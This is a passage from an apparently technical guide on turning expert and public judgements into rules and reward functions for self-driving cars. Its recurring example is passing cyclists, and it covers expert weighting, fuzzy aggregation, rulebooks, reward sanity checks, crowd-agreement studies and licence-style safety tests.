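*Expert Elicitation* reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 applications of the model between 2006 and March 2015 were statistically accurate, which is a good reason to test experts. The evidence that the weights improve the merged answer is harder to assess. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* reports that performance weights beat equal weights in all but one of 33 studies, but that comparison favours performance weights because it used the same seed questions to set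 the weights and to judge the results.

It is fairer to set the weights with some of the seed questions and test them on the rest. Lin and Cheng (2009), in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, left out one question at a time and found that both kinds of weighting did significantly better than the best single expert. In such tests, performance weights still tend to beat equal weights, but by a smaller margin and less reliably. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the method fairly demanding. A developer with three instructors and a simple question may reasonably weight the instructors equally.

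The method is unsuitable for disputes about values, however well it is prepared. A seed question needs a measured answer to compare with, and there is none for how long a car should wait before it breaks the law. Weighting experts by their answers about stopping distances would give the best judges of braking the most say over whether cars should obey the law, although skill at judging braking has no bearing on that question.

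Many disputes involve both facts and values, and the developer can separate them. Suppose two instructors disagree about passing a rider with 0.7 metres to spare. One would accept a 1 per cent chance of the rider swerving that far, and the other only 0.01 per cent. Once they accept the merged estimate of 9 per cent, both will reject the manoeuvre, and the developer doesn't have to decide whose limit is better.

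### Keeping the spread of opinion

Fuzzy sets can merge opinions without immediately reducing them to one number. A value can belong to a fuzzy set to any degree between 0 and 1, rather than being either in or out as in an ordinary set. *Contextual Intelligent Decisions* (Mafeni Mase, Pekaslan and colleagues, 2022) uses fuzzy sets to make the assessment of British lorry drivers fairer. Existing systems count events such as harsh braking and speeding without accounting for the conditions in which they happened.

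The researchers used five workshops to help draw up a list of 31 factors, including rain, tiredness, cameras in the cab and pressure to deliver on time. Then 93 people (20 lorry drivers, 23 researchers, 24 fleet managers and 26 road safety professionals) rated how each factor affects driving, from 1 (strong negative impact) to 9 (strong positive impact), with 5 meaning no impact. Anyone who was unsure could mark a range, such as 5 to 9.

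For each profession, the degree to which a rating x belongs to the fuzzy set is the share of people whose range includes it:

μ(x) = number of ranges that include x / number of people

If three people answer 1–2, 1–3 and 2–4, the rating 2 has a degree of 1, because all three ranges include it, while 3.5 has a degree of one third. A second layer records where the four professions' sets overlap. Every person and every profession counts equally.

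The professions disagreed a lot. Mafeni Mase and colleagues measured agreement by dividing the overlap of two professions' sets by their combined area, which gives 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets that don't overlap. Fleet managers scored below 0.5 against drivers on 27 of the 31 factors and against researchers on 30. Most drivers thought that a camera pointing at the driver makes driving worse, while road safety professionals thought it makes driving better.

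To adjust a driver's risk score, the researchers replaced each fuzzy set with its centre of gravity. This was 2.45 for high time pressure and 3.78 for rain, which average 3.11. They converted the average to a multiplier between 0.5 and 1.5, here 0.76. This lowered the risk score of a simulated driver working in the rain under high time pressure from 83 to 63. For another driver with the same initial score and weather but little time pressure, the score rose to 90.

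Taking the centre of gravity brings back the problem with the branch. If half of the respondents rate a camera at 2 and half at 8, the centre is 5, which means "no impact", a view that every respondent rejected. The fuzzy set preserves the disagreement only until this last step. The researchers also chose the multiplier's range themselves and tested the method on simulated drivers, so the study does not show that adjusted scores predict crashes any better than unadjusted ones.

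The adjustment would do harm in a reward function. It may be fair to blame a lorry driver less for a close pass if a manager demanded a delivery by noon, but the pass is just as dangerous for the cyclist. An agent whose penalties fall by 24 per cent when it is late will learn to take more risks then. It is safer to collect ranges for the clearance a cyclist needs at 40 mph. The smallest clearance that satisfies everybody can then be the threshold for keeping the rule, and the largest that satisfies nobody can be the threshold for breaking it.

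### Leaving rules unranked or splitting them

A rulebook can leave two rules unranked, so the developer can include only the priorities that all the experts share:

rule r ranks above rule r′ only if every expert ranks it above r′

If all 20 instructors put clearance first but disagree about whether staying behind the line matters more than avoiding delay, only the choice between waiting and crossing stays open. This accurately records a dispute about values, but it also lets any instructor veto a priority the others share. If one instructor puts delay above clearance, the priority of clearance over delay is removed for everyone, and a large panel may be left with hardly any priorities.

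If the rulebook permits several trajectories and nobody has decided how to choose among them, the choice will depend on an incidental detail of the software, such as which trajectory comes first in its list. The developer therefore needs an approved fallback, such as choosing the lawful option.

When two groups of experts are each right about a different place or situation, the developer can give the car separate rules. Drivers expect the "Pittsburgh left" in Pittsburgh but not in Leeds. The benchmark ScenicRules uses different rulebooks for different situations. Public opinion also depends on the situation, so merging opinions about different situations into a single weight for obeying the rules would misrepresent them. Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023), in *Self-driving but guided by people*, analysed 1,502 responses to a British survey about a self-driving bus. On a scale from 0 (completely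 disagree) to 10 (completely agree), the average was 7.68 for the statement that the bus should not break the rules to avoid holding up traffic, for instance by crossing double white lines to pass a cyclist at 14 mph, and 7.32 for the statement that it should break the rules to avoid a collision.

Splitting judgements by region, road type or weather leaves fewer for each rule. With five regions, four road types and three kinds of weather, 600 comparisons average only ten per combination. Splitting by region can also make a bad local habit part of the specification. If drivers in one town usually pass cyclists with 80 centimetres to spare, local instructors may accept that gap, even though cyclists there are as easily injured as anywhere else.

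### Learning several rewards

A reward model normally learns one reward function from everyone's choices. The developer can instead learn several, each with a share πₖ of the experts, by extending the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = Σ πₖ × exp(Gₖ(A)) / (exp(Gₖ(A)) + exp(Gₖ(B)))

If 12 instructors choose to cross and eight choose to wait, all 20 may find the decision close, or each group may firmly hold its view. The developer can tell which only by having the same instructors choose repeatedly, and so has to record who made each choice.

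A distribution of rewards still doesn't determine what the car should do. Suppose all 20 instructors give clearance a weight of 10 and the line a weight of 2, but 15 of them give each second of delay a weight of 0.1 and the other five give it 0.3. Behind the rider at 12 mph, crossing the line has a penalty of 3.6 for everyone, while a 20-second wait has a penalty of 2 for the patient group and 6 for the impatient one. The average penalty for waiting is 3, so a car that minimises the average waits, while a car that minimises the worst penalty to either group crosses, because 3.6 is less than 6. The second rule lets five impatient instructors decide that the car will break the law, even though it sounds more cautious than the first.

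The average also has a weakness, because it treats the two groups' numbers as if they were in the same unit. In the Bradley-Terry model, more consistent choices produce larger differences between returns, so a firm minority can outweigh a hesitant majority. Whether the minority should have that much influence is another question of values.

### Who should settle disputes about values

Driving experts are best qualified to predict what will happen on the road, but not to decide how much a minute of delay is worth. The specialists surveyed in *Driverless Futures?* were far less insistent than the public that self-driving vehicles should always follow the formal rules. A developer who leaves such questions to a panel of experts can still influence the answer by choosing who sits on the panel.

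Manufacturers face more direct distrust. *How should automated vehicles (AVs) interpret the rules of the road?* (Ricci, Shergold and Parkhurst, 2021) reports on eight focus groups with 65 people in the Bristol area. One participant feared decisions about whom a car should protect in a crash and did not trust car companies to make them. Another group expected standardised national rules. A participant also doubted that programmers know what is safe for other road users, noting that cyclists learn to ride in the middle of the road to be visible, yet even police officers had objected to this. The groups were better educated than the general population and met soon after two fatal crashes involving automated driving, so the study is better evidence of which concerns exist than of how common they are.

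Regulators can bind every manufacturer, and voters can hold a government to account. In workshops that Reed and colleagues held with 15 people, one participant wanted a legal framework "set by society and not by the manufacturers of the vehicle". Another asked what would happen if the law was wrong. Regulators also leave gaps that somebody has to fill before the car can drive. For example, the Highway Code requires "more space" above 30 mph but gives no distance.

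Reed and colleagues want the communities that share the road with self-driving vehicles to help write ethical goal functions, which are mathematical descriptions of how society expects a system to behave. A government agency would be in charge. The functions could differ between places and change over time.

Their survey shows how hard it is to get such a function from opinions. They linked 28 statements to eight values, such as safety, cost and legality, and calculated a priority for each value from people's agreement with the statements. Legality came out low, apparently because some of its statements were about breaking a rule to avoid a collision or let an emergency vehicle pass. Yet the researchers, who also used a ranking exercise, concluded that legality was among the three most prominent values. Some workshop participants wanted the bus to always obey the rules, while the survey respondents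 made an exception for avoiding collisions. The choice of questions therefore partly determined the priorities that the researchers wanted the public to set.

In *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2024) propose a procedure that relies less on the researchers' list. They start with attributes such as physical damage, psychological damage and legality. Members of the public rank these in high-risk and low-risk scenarios, explain their rankings and add any missing attributes. Regulators then check the result against the law, and the process repeats as attitudes change. The paper gives no results, and rankings alone would not supply the weights that a reward function needs. But a cyclist could check the explicit list to see whether fear counts as damage, which is not possible with a reward model trained on anonymous votes.

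These positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because the parties are good at different things. Experts can estimate how often a 1.1-metre pass ends in a collision. The public can say how much risk and delay it will accept, provided that cyclists' answers get extra weight. Cyclists bear the risk, while most other people in the survey would be in the bus or the car. Regulators can turn the answer into a limit that applies to every manufacturer. Developers can then choose how gently the car brakes, but not whether it may cross a solid line to save 20 seconds.

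### The cost of discarding ambiguous cases

Developers can avoid all these methods by deleting the cases on which experts disagree, as was done with ambiguous pairs for DriveJudge, an automated judge of driving. Deletion makes sense if a rater pressed the wrong key or the video didn't show the rider's elbow. Otherwise it tends to remove the difficult situations, where expert knowledge is most valuable.

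Discarding images on which annotators disagree can remove more of some kinds than others. Keeping only the *CoLT-Drive* images on which all three annotators agreed exactly would remove about a sixth of those with harmless objects but more than a third of those with road hazards. An agent trained on the rest would therefore have fewer examples of hazards such as potholes to learn from.

Deleting ambiguous cases also inflates test results. Suppose an agent chooses an acceptable action in 95 per cent of clear cases and 60 per cent of ambiguous ones. If a fifth of all cases are ambiguous, its true rate is 88 per cent, but its score on a test without them is 95 per cent.

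In the invented comparison of three ways to deal with the rider at 9 mph, instructors preferred crossing to waiting by only 12 to 8. If the developer drops every pair with less than 75 per cent agreement, that comparison is lost, leaving only the comparisons of crossing and waiting with squeezing past. The reward model will still rank crossing above waiting, but only because crossing beat squeezing past by one vote more than waiting did. The car will still choose between crossing and waiting, but the developer has removed the evidence that the choice was close.

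It is better to keep pairs of clips that experts disagree on and train the reward model to predict the actual split, such as 60 to 40, instead of a clear win for one clip. Disputed clips also belong in the test set, with a separate score, so that a regulator or a cyclist can see how the car behaves in situations where the experts disagreed.

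## Checking the rules and the reward before training

Once a developer has merged the experts' judgements into rules and weights, they can test the reward function before training an agent by writing down a few drives and calculating the return of each. Training an agent and watching it drive is also a test, but it takes a lot of computing and the result is hard to interpret. If the car passes a cyclist too closely, the reward function may favour close passes, or the agent may not have learned to pass properly yet.

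### Eight sanity checks

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, propose eight checks, each of which looks for a common fault:

1. Unsafe shaping: the reward contains hints about how to drive, and nobody has shown that they leave the best policy unchanged.
2. Wrong preference order: people agree that one drive is better than another, but the worse one has the higher return.
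3. Wrong tolerance of risk: the reward favours driving over staying parked even at a crash rate that people would not accept.
4. Loopholes: an agent can collect reward through behaviour nobody wants, such as driving in circles to earn progress points.
5. Missing attributes: no term measures an outcome that matters, such as the passengers' comfort.
6. Redundant attributes: two terms measure the same outcome, such as a collision penalty and a repair bill that both count damage to the car.
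7. Trial and error: the designers adjusted the reward until an agent drove well.
8. Incomplete description: the designers have not written down the full reward function, the discount factor, the length of a time step or what ends a drive.

A reward function that fails any of checks 1 to 5 has a fault. Failing one of the last three is only a warning.

Designers can look for loopholes in a reward on paper, although they usually discover them by watching a trained agent. They write down a drive with the suspected bad behaviour and the same drive without it, then compare the returns. With the earlier bonus for keeping a two-second gap, a short hand calculation shows that a car that stays behind the cyclist for a minute after the road has widened earns a net 12 points, while a car that passes at once earns none.

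### The order of two drives

To check the preference order, the developer takes two drives, A and B, on which people agree, and tests whether the returns agree too:

A is worse than B ⇔ G(A) < G(B)

Knox and colleagues compare a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They assume that everyone with a stake would prefer the parked car.

Suppose the route is 10 kilometres long and the reward function gives the car 1 point per kilometre. A parked car gets 0. If a crash costs 3 points, a car that crashes halfway gets 5 − 3 = 2, which is more than it would get for staying parked. If a crash costs 100 points, the same drive gets 5 − 100 = −95, and the outcomes are ranked correctly, with 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −95 for the crash.

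A single pair that the return ranks in the wrong order proves that the reward has a fault, but it shows how serious the fault is only if people feel strongly about that pair. The developer should therefore choose cases that nobody disputes. All the instructors would presumably agree that on an empty road with a broken centre line, passing the cyclist with 1.5 metres to spare is better than passing with 0.7. Whether the car should wait or cross a solid line is a poor test, because the instructors are evenly split and either ranking would match half of them.

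### How many crashes the reward tolerates

A reward function can put the three drives in the right order and still tolerate far too many crashes. To find out how many, the developer looks for the indifference point. This is the probability p of success at which a gamble between a successful drive and a crash is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

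With the returns from the example, this becomes:

0 = 10p − 95(1 − p), so p = 95/105 ≈ 0.905

The ratio p/(1 − p) is 9.5, so there are 9.5 successful drives for every crash. Each crash also comes after half a route, which gives the distance driven per collision:

(9.5 + 0.5) × 10 km = 100 km

Under this reward function, a car that crashes once every 101 kilometres should be on the road. Few people would allow that. If people would tolerate one crash in a million kilometres, the penalty for a crash would have to be a million points.

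A trained agent may crash less often than the indifference point allows, because it still gains by avoiding crashes when it can do so without losing progress. Cornelisse and colleagues set the collision penalty equal to the reward for reaching the goal, so driving scored higher than standing still as long as the agent crashed in fewer than half of its drives. Their trained policy crashed far less often than that. The indifference point matters when safety and progress conflict. Under a reward of 1 point per kilometre and a penalty of 100 points per crash, the car should accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting a cyclist to gain more than 100 metres.

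One argument against large collision penalties is that an agent that still drives badly will correctly learn to stay put, as GT Sophy did when it pulled over and let everyone pass. Knox and colleagues reply that the penalty should express how much risk people accept, which doesn't depend on how well the agent currently drives. They suggest starting with a reasonably good policy, or with a small collision penalty that is raised to its true value during training.

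### What the checks found in published rewards

Knox and colleagues applied their checks to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, all now more than five years old. They were confident that 13 used reward shaping. Two of these penalised the car for overlapping the oncoming lane, which would discourage it from moving over to give a cyclist room. Another penalised lane changes, which can be the safest response to another car driving erratically.

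"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" examined ten publications in detail and, for nine of them, estimated the total reward for staying parked and for crashing halfway through a trip. Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher total for crashing. Even the strictest of the nine would have allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17.

The figure for drunk teenagers is rough. Knox and colleagues multiplied the rate of police-reported crashes for that age group by 37, an estimate of the added risk from alcohol. It excludes minor collisions that nobody reports, but these are unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000. One of the nine reward functions was for a racing video game, and the researchers say real-world standards should not apply to it.

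The survey can't show how common such faults are today, but at least one current reward function has a similar weakness. In the simulator with the map of Tartu, the penalty for a crash at 10 metres per second equals the reward for reaching eight waypoints. Counting only those two terms, a car that reaches nine waypoints and then crashes scores higher than one that never moves.

### Tuning by trial and error

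Eight of the author teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions, and all eight had used trial and error. They chose terms and weights, trained an agent, watched it drive and changed the reward until they were satisfied. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found the same practice outside driving. Of 24 experts in reinforcement learning, 92 per cent said they had designed their latest reward function this way.

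A reward can come to suit one particular training set-up. Booth and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where an agent has to eat as often as possible but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. They ranked reward functions by how well agents trained with them did the task. When they changed the learning algorithm, the learning rate or the discount factor, the new ranking correlated only weakly with the old one. Jaeger and colleagues found a similar effect in driving, where which of two CARLA rewards did better depended on the size of the training updates. A developer who tunes the clearance weight on short training runs may therefore find that the car drives differently after the final, long run.

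Booth and colleagues then asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could in the grid world, choosing the reward function, the algorithm and its settings themselves. Sixty-eight per cent chose a reward function that suited their own set-up but did worse than another in general. Fifty-three per cent wrote one whose best policy did not perform the intended task. These experts were working on a toy problem with only four numbers to set, so there is little reason to expect better from people who set a dozen weights for a car.

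Many of the experts had judged how good each situation was by itself, but an agent adds up reward over time. A designer might give half a point per second for following the cyclist at a safe gap and one point per second for passing well. A minute of following then earns 30 points, while a three-second pass earns 3.

Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in reward design in two cases. Designers may tune shaping terms, which exist only to help the agent learn, if they keep them separate from the true reward. They may also change the true reward if an agent's behaviour has taught them something about what they want. For example, if a trained car tailgates cyclists and the developer realises that no rule covers following distance, they can add one to correct the omission. This second case does not cover raising the weight on progress just because the latest agent drives too cautiously.

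### A score for agreement with an expert

The comparison of two drives gives a yes or a no. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, extend it to a whole ranking with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. An expert ranks several drives, the developer ranks the same drives by their returns, and the coefficient compares the two rankings pair by pair:

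σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the returns, and Y is the number tied only in the expert's ranking. The result is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Without ties, it equals the alignment score that Ma and colleagues used to discard unpromising rewards for Gran Turismo.

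Suppose an instructor says that behind the rider at 12 mph, waiting is best, crossing the line is second and squeezing past is worst. The three sets of weights from the earlier example then score as follows:

| Weights (clearance, line, delay) | Order by return | Pairs in agreement | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 0.1 | Wait, cross, squeeze | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| 10, 2, 0.3 | Cross, wait, squeeze | 2 of 3 | 0.33 |
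| 3, 2, 0.3 | Squeeze, cross, wait | 0 of 3 | −1 |

The returns, and so the coefficient, depend on the discount factor as well as the weights. The middle row ignores discounting, so the penalty is 3.6 for crossing and 6 for waiting. With a discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, the penalty for crossing right away falls to 3.2. The penalty for waiting falls further, to 1.7, because it builds up over the 34 seconds behind the rider. The car would now wait, and the coefficient rises to 1 although the weights are the same. Knox and colleagues leave discounting out of their calculations, so a reward function could pass their checks and still train a car to make different trade-offs.

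The expert can also rank gambles. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a successful drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A policy that succeeds nine times in ten and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. An expert asked to rank only the three certain outcomes would agree completely with the reward function. If the expert also ranks this gamble below staying parked, the coefficient drops to 0.67.

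The coefficient weights every pair equally, so ranking a crash above a safe drive lowers it no more than a ranking mistake about lane position. Developers should therefore check which pairs are in disagreement as well as the coefficient itself.

Muslimani and colleagues had 11 practitioners choose between reward functions in the same grid world of food and water, with and without the coefficient. With it, they picked a reward function that trained a good agent 41 per cent more often, and nine of the 11 preferred to have it. The result is encouraging, but the study was very small and its task involved no traffic. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the coefficient from reward tuning to reward learning. A developer who trains a reward model to score well on the coefficient needs new rankings to check the model, because it has already been fitted to the old ones.

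The choice of drives also limits what any of these comparisons can find. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a program that searches for road situations likely to expose a bad reward. Some of the most useful situations it found looked easy. In one, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with only two other vehicles. The experiment used simulated designers, so it doesn't show how well people would use such suggestions, but it is a good reason to test situations that look safe as well as those that look dangerous.

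### The Reasonable Crowd

A developer can also compare a set of rules with the choices of many people. Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, did this at the self-driving company Motional. They simulated 576 drives through 92 traffic scenarios. They recruited 65 people through an online marketplace for small tasks, all of whom reported more than 20,000 miles of driving in North America and passed a test with easy examples. These annotators watched two drives through the same scenario and picked the more reasonable one. They made 40,560 choices across 1,682 pairs, about 24 per pair.

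Experts at the company wrote 14 rules with violation scores. The rules forbid collisions with people and with vehicles, and require the car to:

- stay on the road, on the correct side and in its lane
- keep its distance from pedestrians on and off the road, from parked cars, and from vehicles to the left, to the right and ahead
- slow down visibly for pedestrians in its path
- yield to vehicles with the right of way
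- obey the speed limit

The experts arranged these in a rulebook without seeing the crowd's choices. Helou and colleagues also trained several models on those choices, using the same 14 violation scores, and tested them on scenarios left out of training. A prediction counted as correct if it favoured the drive with the higher Bradley-Terry score.

| Model or person | Correct |
|---|---|
| Expert rulebook, on the 1,564 pairs it could rank | 78.9% |
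| Rulebook, with a small learned model for the other 118 pairs | 78.4% |
| Logistic regression, which learns a weighted sum | 79.1% |
| Random forest, a vote among many decision trees | 82.3% |
| Median annotator | 84.1% |

The rulebook matched the crowd's ranking on 78.9 per cent of pairs, which is good given that the median annotator matched it on only 84.1 per cent. Where the annotators were almost evenly split, the rulebook with its learned helper was right 57 per cent of the time, little better than chance, but errors on these pairs hardly matter. Errors matter more on the 763 pairs where over 90 per cent of annotators chose the same drive. It was still wrong on 13 per cent of these, and a developer should watch those hundred or so pairs.

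A comparison of two drives shows the weakness of strict priorities. In the first, the car came much too close to a vehicle on its right. In the second, it strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. Under the rulebook, staying on the correct side of the road took priority over clearance on the right, so the first drive ranked higher. All 14 annotators chose the second. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring a violation of the higher-priority rule if it stays below a threshold learned from the data.

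In another case, the car hit a pedestrian in one drive and a vehicle in the other. The rulebook ranked the drive with the vehicle collision as better, as did 29 of 34 annotators. Both learned models, the logistic regression and the random forest, ranked the drive with the pedestrian collision as better. Their training indicated that a pedestrian's life matters more than a clean lane change only to the extent that the crowd's choices implied it.

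Their overall scores would not have shown this, because only about 14 per cent of the pairs contained a collision. A model that got all of these wrong and every other pair right would score 86 per cent, which is higher than any score in the table, including the median annotator's.

The crowd's choices also showed that some thresholds were badly set. In one pair of drives, the car passed a pedestrian on the road, slowly in one and much faster in the other. The fast pass violated the clearance rule less, but 33 of 34 annotators preferred the slow one. The rule already required more clearance at higher speeds, but apparently not enough. A clearance rule for cyclists could easily have the same fault, although this can't be confirmed from the data, which contain no bicycles.

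### Different priorities for different situations

Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, tested a newer rulebook, with 19 rules in seven groups, on the same data. The developer ranks the groups instead of the individual rules. The default order puts safety-critical rules first, followed by rules about keeping to the road's layout. Without any training on the crowd's choices, the rulebook matched them on 80.9 per cent of pairs. Adjusting thresholds such as the minimum clearance raised this to 81.8 per cent. Both figures are within the margin of error of the random forest's 82.3 per cent. Chang and colleagues had some help from the earlier study, since they drew on its rules.

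They then let the order of the groups vary between scenarios, with the safety-critical group always first. Agreement rose to between 85 and 86 per cent. In one scenario, several pedestrians walked up close to the car. The default order favoured a lane change to restore the clearance, but most annotators wanted the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians had caused the problem. Ranking predictable behaviour above clearance fixed this mismatch.

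The idea is sound, but the gain is probably smaller than it looks. The other four groups can be ordered in 24 ways, and each scenario has only about 18 pairs. Choosing the best order for so few pairs will produce some improvement by luck, and Chang and colleagues describe no held-out pairs for this step. A car on the road would also have to classify its situation before choosing an order.

The cyclist is a good test of the default order. The order appears to place staying on the correct side of the road above clearance to people outside vehicles, so it would rank squeezing past the cyclist above crossing the line to pass. It would rank waiting above both, because progress comes near the bottom.

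Chang and colleagues also changed the wording of some rules. By default, a car breaks the rule about keeping to the correct side of the road if any part of it is over the line. When they counted only the car's centre, 69 preferences changed and agreement fell by two percentage points. Under that wording, a 1.8-metre-wide car that passes the cyclist with 0.8 metres of its width over the line does not break the rule, because its centre is still 10 centimetres inside.

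Another change was to how the program decides whether a vehicle is ahead of the car or beside it. This changed only 23 preferences, but in 251 cases a different rule decided the outcome. A rulebook's preferences can therefore match the crowd's for the wrong reason, and may stop matching them on roads that look different.

### Whether agreement makes a rule safe

The annotators in these studies watched short simulated videos and judged which drive was more reasonable. Helou and colleagues say speed and comfort are hard to judge in these videos, and the videos did not always show whether the car had hit something. The annotators also had no information about how often such manoeuvres end in an injury.

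In one pair, the car changed lanes to keep its distance from a pedestrian beside the road. None of the 14 annotators preferred this to driving on, which Helou and colleagues took as a sign that the clearance threshold might be too strict. They may be right, but pedestrians rarely step into the road, so a driver can pass thousands of them too closely without learning that the gap was too small. Drivers who follow too closely without knowing it, as many did in the study of following distances, would probably approve of the same distances on video.

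Developers can't learn from more annotator votes whether 1.5 metres is enough room for a cyclist. They need data on how far riders swerve and how often close passes injure them. Annotators are better at finding mistakes in how a rule is written. If all 14 reject a preference derived from the rulebook, somebody should find out why, because the cause is often a threshold or priority that the experts didn't intend. Relaxing a safety rule because people find it fussy still requires evidence about injuries.

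Agreement among road users matters for rules meant to meet other people's expectations, such as yielding politely or not holding up a queue, because these rules are supposed to capture roughly what most road users find reasonable.

### Replaying rules on recorded traffic

A program can also check rules written in logic against recordings of ordinary traffic. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) wrote German rules for dual carriageways in temporal logic. They then counted how often drivers broke each rule in recordings from two merging points, one in Germany and one in China.

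| Rule | Measure | German site | Chinese site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge in turn where a lane ends | Share of vehicles breaking it | About 1% | Over 2% |
| Keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead | Share of time | About 8% | About 4% |
| Leave a safe distance to the vehicle behind when changing lanes | Share of lane changes | About 25% | About 25% |

When a quarter of all lane changes break a rule, either the drivers or the formula could be wrong. Esterle and colleagues would suspect the formula if violations were close to 100 per cent, since hardly any driver would then be obeying the law, but a quarter is too low for this test to show which is wrong.

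The number of violations found also depends on values that the law doesn't specify, such as reaction time. If two cars travel at 50 km/h and brake equally well, the following driver needs a gap of 14 metres if they take one second to react, but no gap if they react instantly. Esterle and colleagues assumed a reaction time of one second, and they say this is why they found many more violations than an earlier study.

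Another rule requires an overtaking driver to go "substantially" faster than the vehicle being overtaken. German courts have set the minimum difference at 10 km/h for lorries, and Esterle and colleagues used the same figure for cars. Drivers at the Chinese site broke this rule much more often than those at the German one. German law does not apply to drivers in China, who may also have been in denser traffic or following a different custom.

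A low violation count can also be misleading if the rule rarely applies. The rule about changing lanes, for example, applies only at the moment of the change. It produced almost no violations when measured against the whole recording, and the problem appeared only when Esterle and colleagues divided by the time during which the rule applied. A rule that never applies can never be violated, and the motorway definition of overtaking by Rizaldi and colleagues has this problem when a car passes the cyclist. Esterle and colleagues point out that German courts already count passing a vehicle as overtaking, and they changed the definition to match.

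They also used the recordings to correct their definitions several times before they trusted the counts. This is useful but carries the same risk as tuning a reward by trial and error. A developer who keeps adjusting a rule until most drivers obey it ends up describing how people drive, including their bad habits. The developer should change a formula because it misstates the law, and ask a lawyer or an examiner to decide whether it does. The lawyer or examiner can judge a sample of the moments that the program flagged, along with some that it didn't, without seeing the formula.

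The clearance rule for cyclists, G (alongside → d ≥ 1.5), would need this kind of review. Replayed on city traffic, it would flag every car standing in a queue while a cyclist rides past half a metre away. An examiner would say these drivers had done nothing wrong, so the developer could limit the rule to cars moving faster than the bicycle. If the remaining violations are cars passing at 30 mph only a metre from the cyclist, the rule is correctly flagging unsafe passes, and the developer should leave the threshold at 1.5 metres and keep those drives out of the demonstrations.

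## Checking the trained driving agent

A reward function can pass every check on paper and still produce a car that drives badly. If a policy hits the cyclist in one pass out of 100,000 and each collision takes 100 points off the return, the collisions lower the average return by only 0.001. If returns normally vary by about a point from one drive to the next, the developer has to average about a million drives before the random error in the average shrinks to that size. Training may well end before the algorithm has corrected the fault.

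The policy can also learn something other than what the developer meant to reward. If every cyclist in the simulator rides upright, a policy that leaves room for tall, narrow objects earns the same return as one that leaves room for cyclists. On the road, the first policy may pass too close to a low recumbent bicycle. The developer therefore has to test the agent as well as the reward.

### Removing one rule and retraining

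To find out whether a rule affects the driving, the developer can remove it, train a second agent and compare the two, as Abouelazm and colleagues did with their risk term. In the cyclist example, the developer would remove the penalty for clearances under 1.5 metres. If the agent trained without the penalty passes at 0.7 metres and the original passes at 1.5, the penalty works. If both leave 1.5 metres, another term may have the same effect, such as a collision penalty in a simulator whose riders swerve. If both pass at 0.7, the penalty is probably too small.

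Two agents trained with the same reward can differ by chance, so each version needs several training runs. Removing ten rules one at a time, with five runs per version, takes 55 runs, including five with all the rules in place. Removing every pair of rules takes another 225, and without those runs the developer may not discover that two rules have overlapping effects, so that removing only one changes little. These comparisons measure how much a rule changes the driving, but a large change does not show that the rule is correct.

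### Searching for loopholes

An agent that exploits a loophole in the reward earns a high return, so the developer has to measure what the reward leaves out, such as how long the car stays behind a cyclist after the road has widened. A search program can then repeatedly vary the cyclist's speed, the lane width and the oncoming traffic, keeping the changes that make this delay longer.

Such a search can prove that a fault exists, but it can't show how often the fault would occur on real roads. If the search finds nothing, there may still be a fault that depends on something nobody varied. The search program also needs limits on the situations it can create, because any car will hit a cyclist who falls directly in front of it.

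### A licence test and a crash rate

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose two tests for outside evaluators who cannot inspect the software. The Driver Licensing Test puts the car through known situations, and the Driving Intelligence Test estimates how often it crashes in ordinary traffic. The researchers tried both tests on Autoware.Universe, a free driving program, in a simulation of the Mcity test track in Michigan. Autoware.Universe consists of separate modules rather than one learned policy, but the tests use only the car's behaviour, so they would work for a learned policy too.

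The licensing test covers 14 situations, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Each situation has between 33 and 84 cases with different distances and speeds. The researchers graded each case by how hard the car has to brake to avoid a crash. For cut-ins, they compared the required braking with how hard drivers braked in 11,701 recorded cut-ins. In a high-risk case, the car has to brake harder than about 99 per cent of those drivers did. The researchers left out trivial cases and those in which a crash is unavoidable. The car drives each case three times and fails the whole situation if it collides even once.

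The test should include easy cases because self-driving cars crash in those too. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which over 90 per cent of self-driving car crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

Autoware.Universe passed 6 of the 14 situations in 2025. It crashed in all 51 cases where an oncoming car drifted into its lane, and it hit a pedestrian who was away from the crosswalk in 26 of 33 cases. In one of those 26, the pedestrian was almost 15 metres away at the start. This should have been an easy case, but the car braked late and weakly.

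Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, report new results for the licensing test, now called the Behavioral Competency Test. The software again passed six situations, but four results had changed:

| Situation | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | Failed 14 of 46 cases | Passed all 36 cases |
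| A car in the next lane drifts over | Failed 7 of 46 cases | Passed all 36 cases |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | Passed all 53 cases | Crashed in 2.6% of runs (91 cases) |
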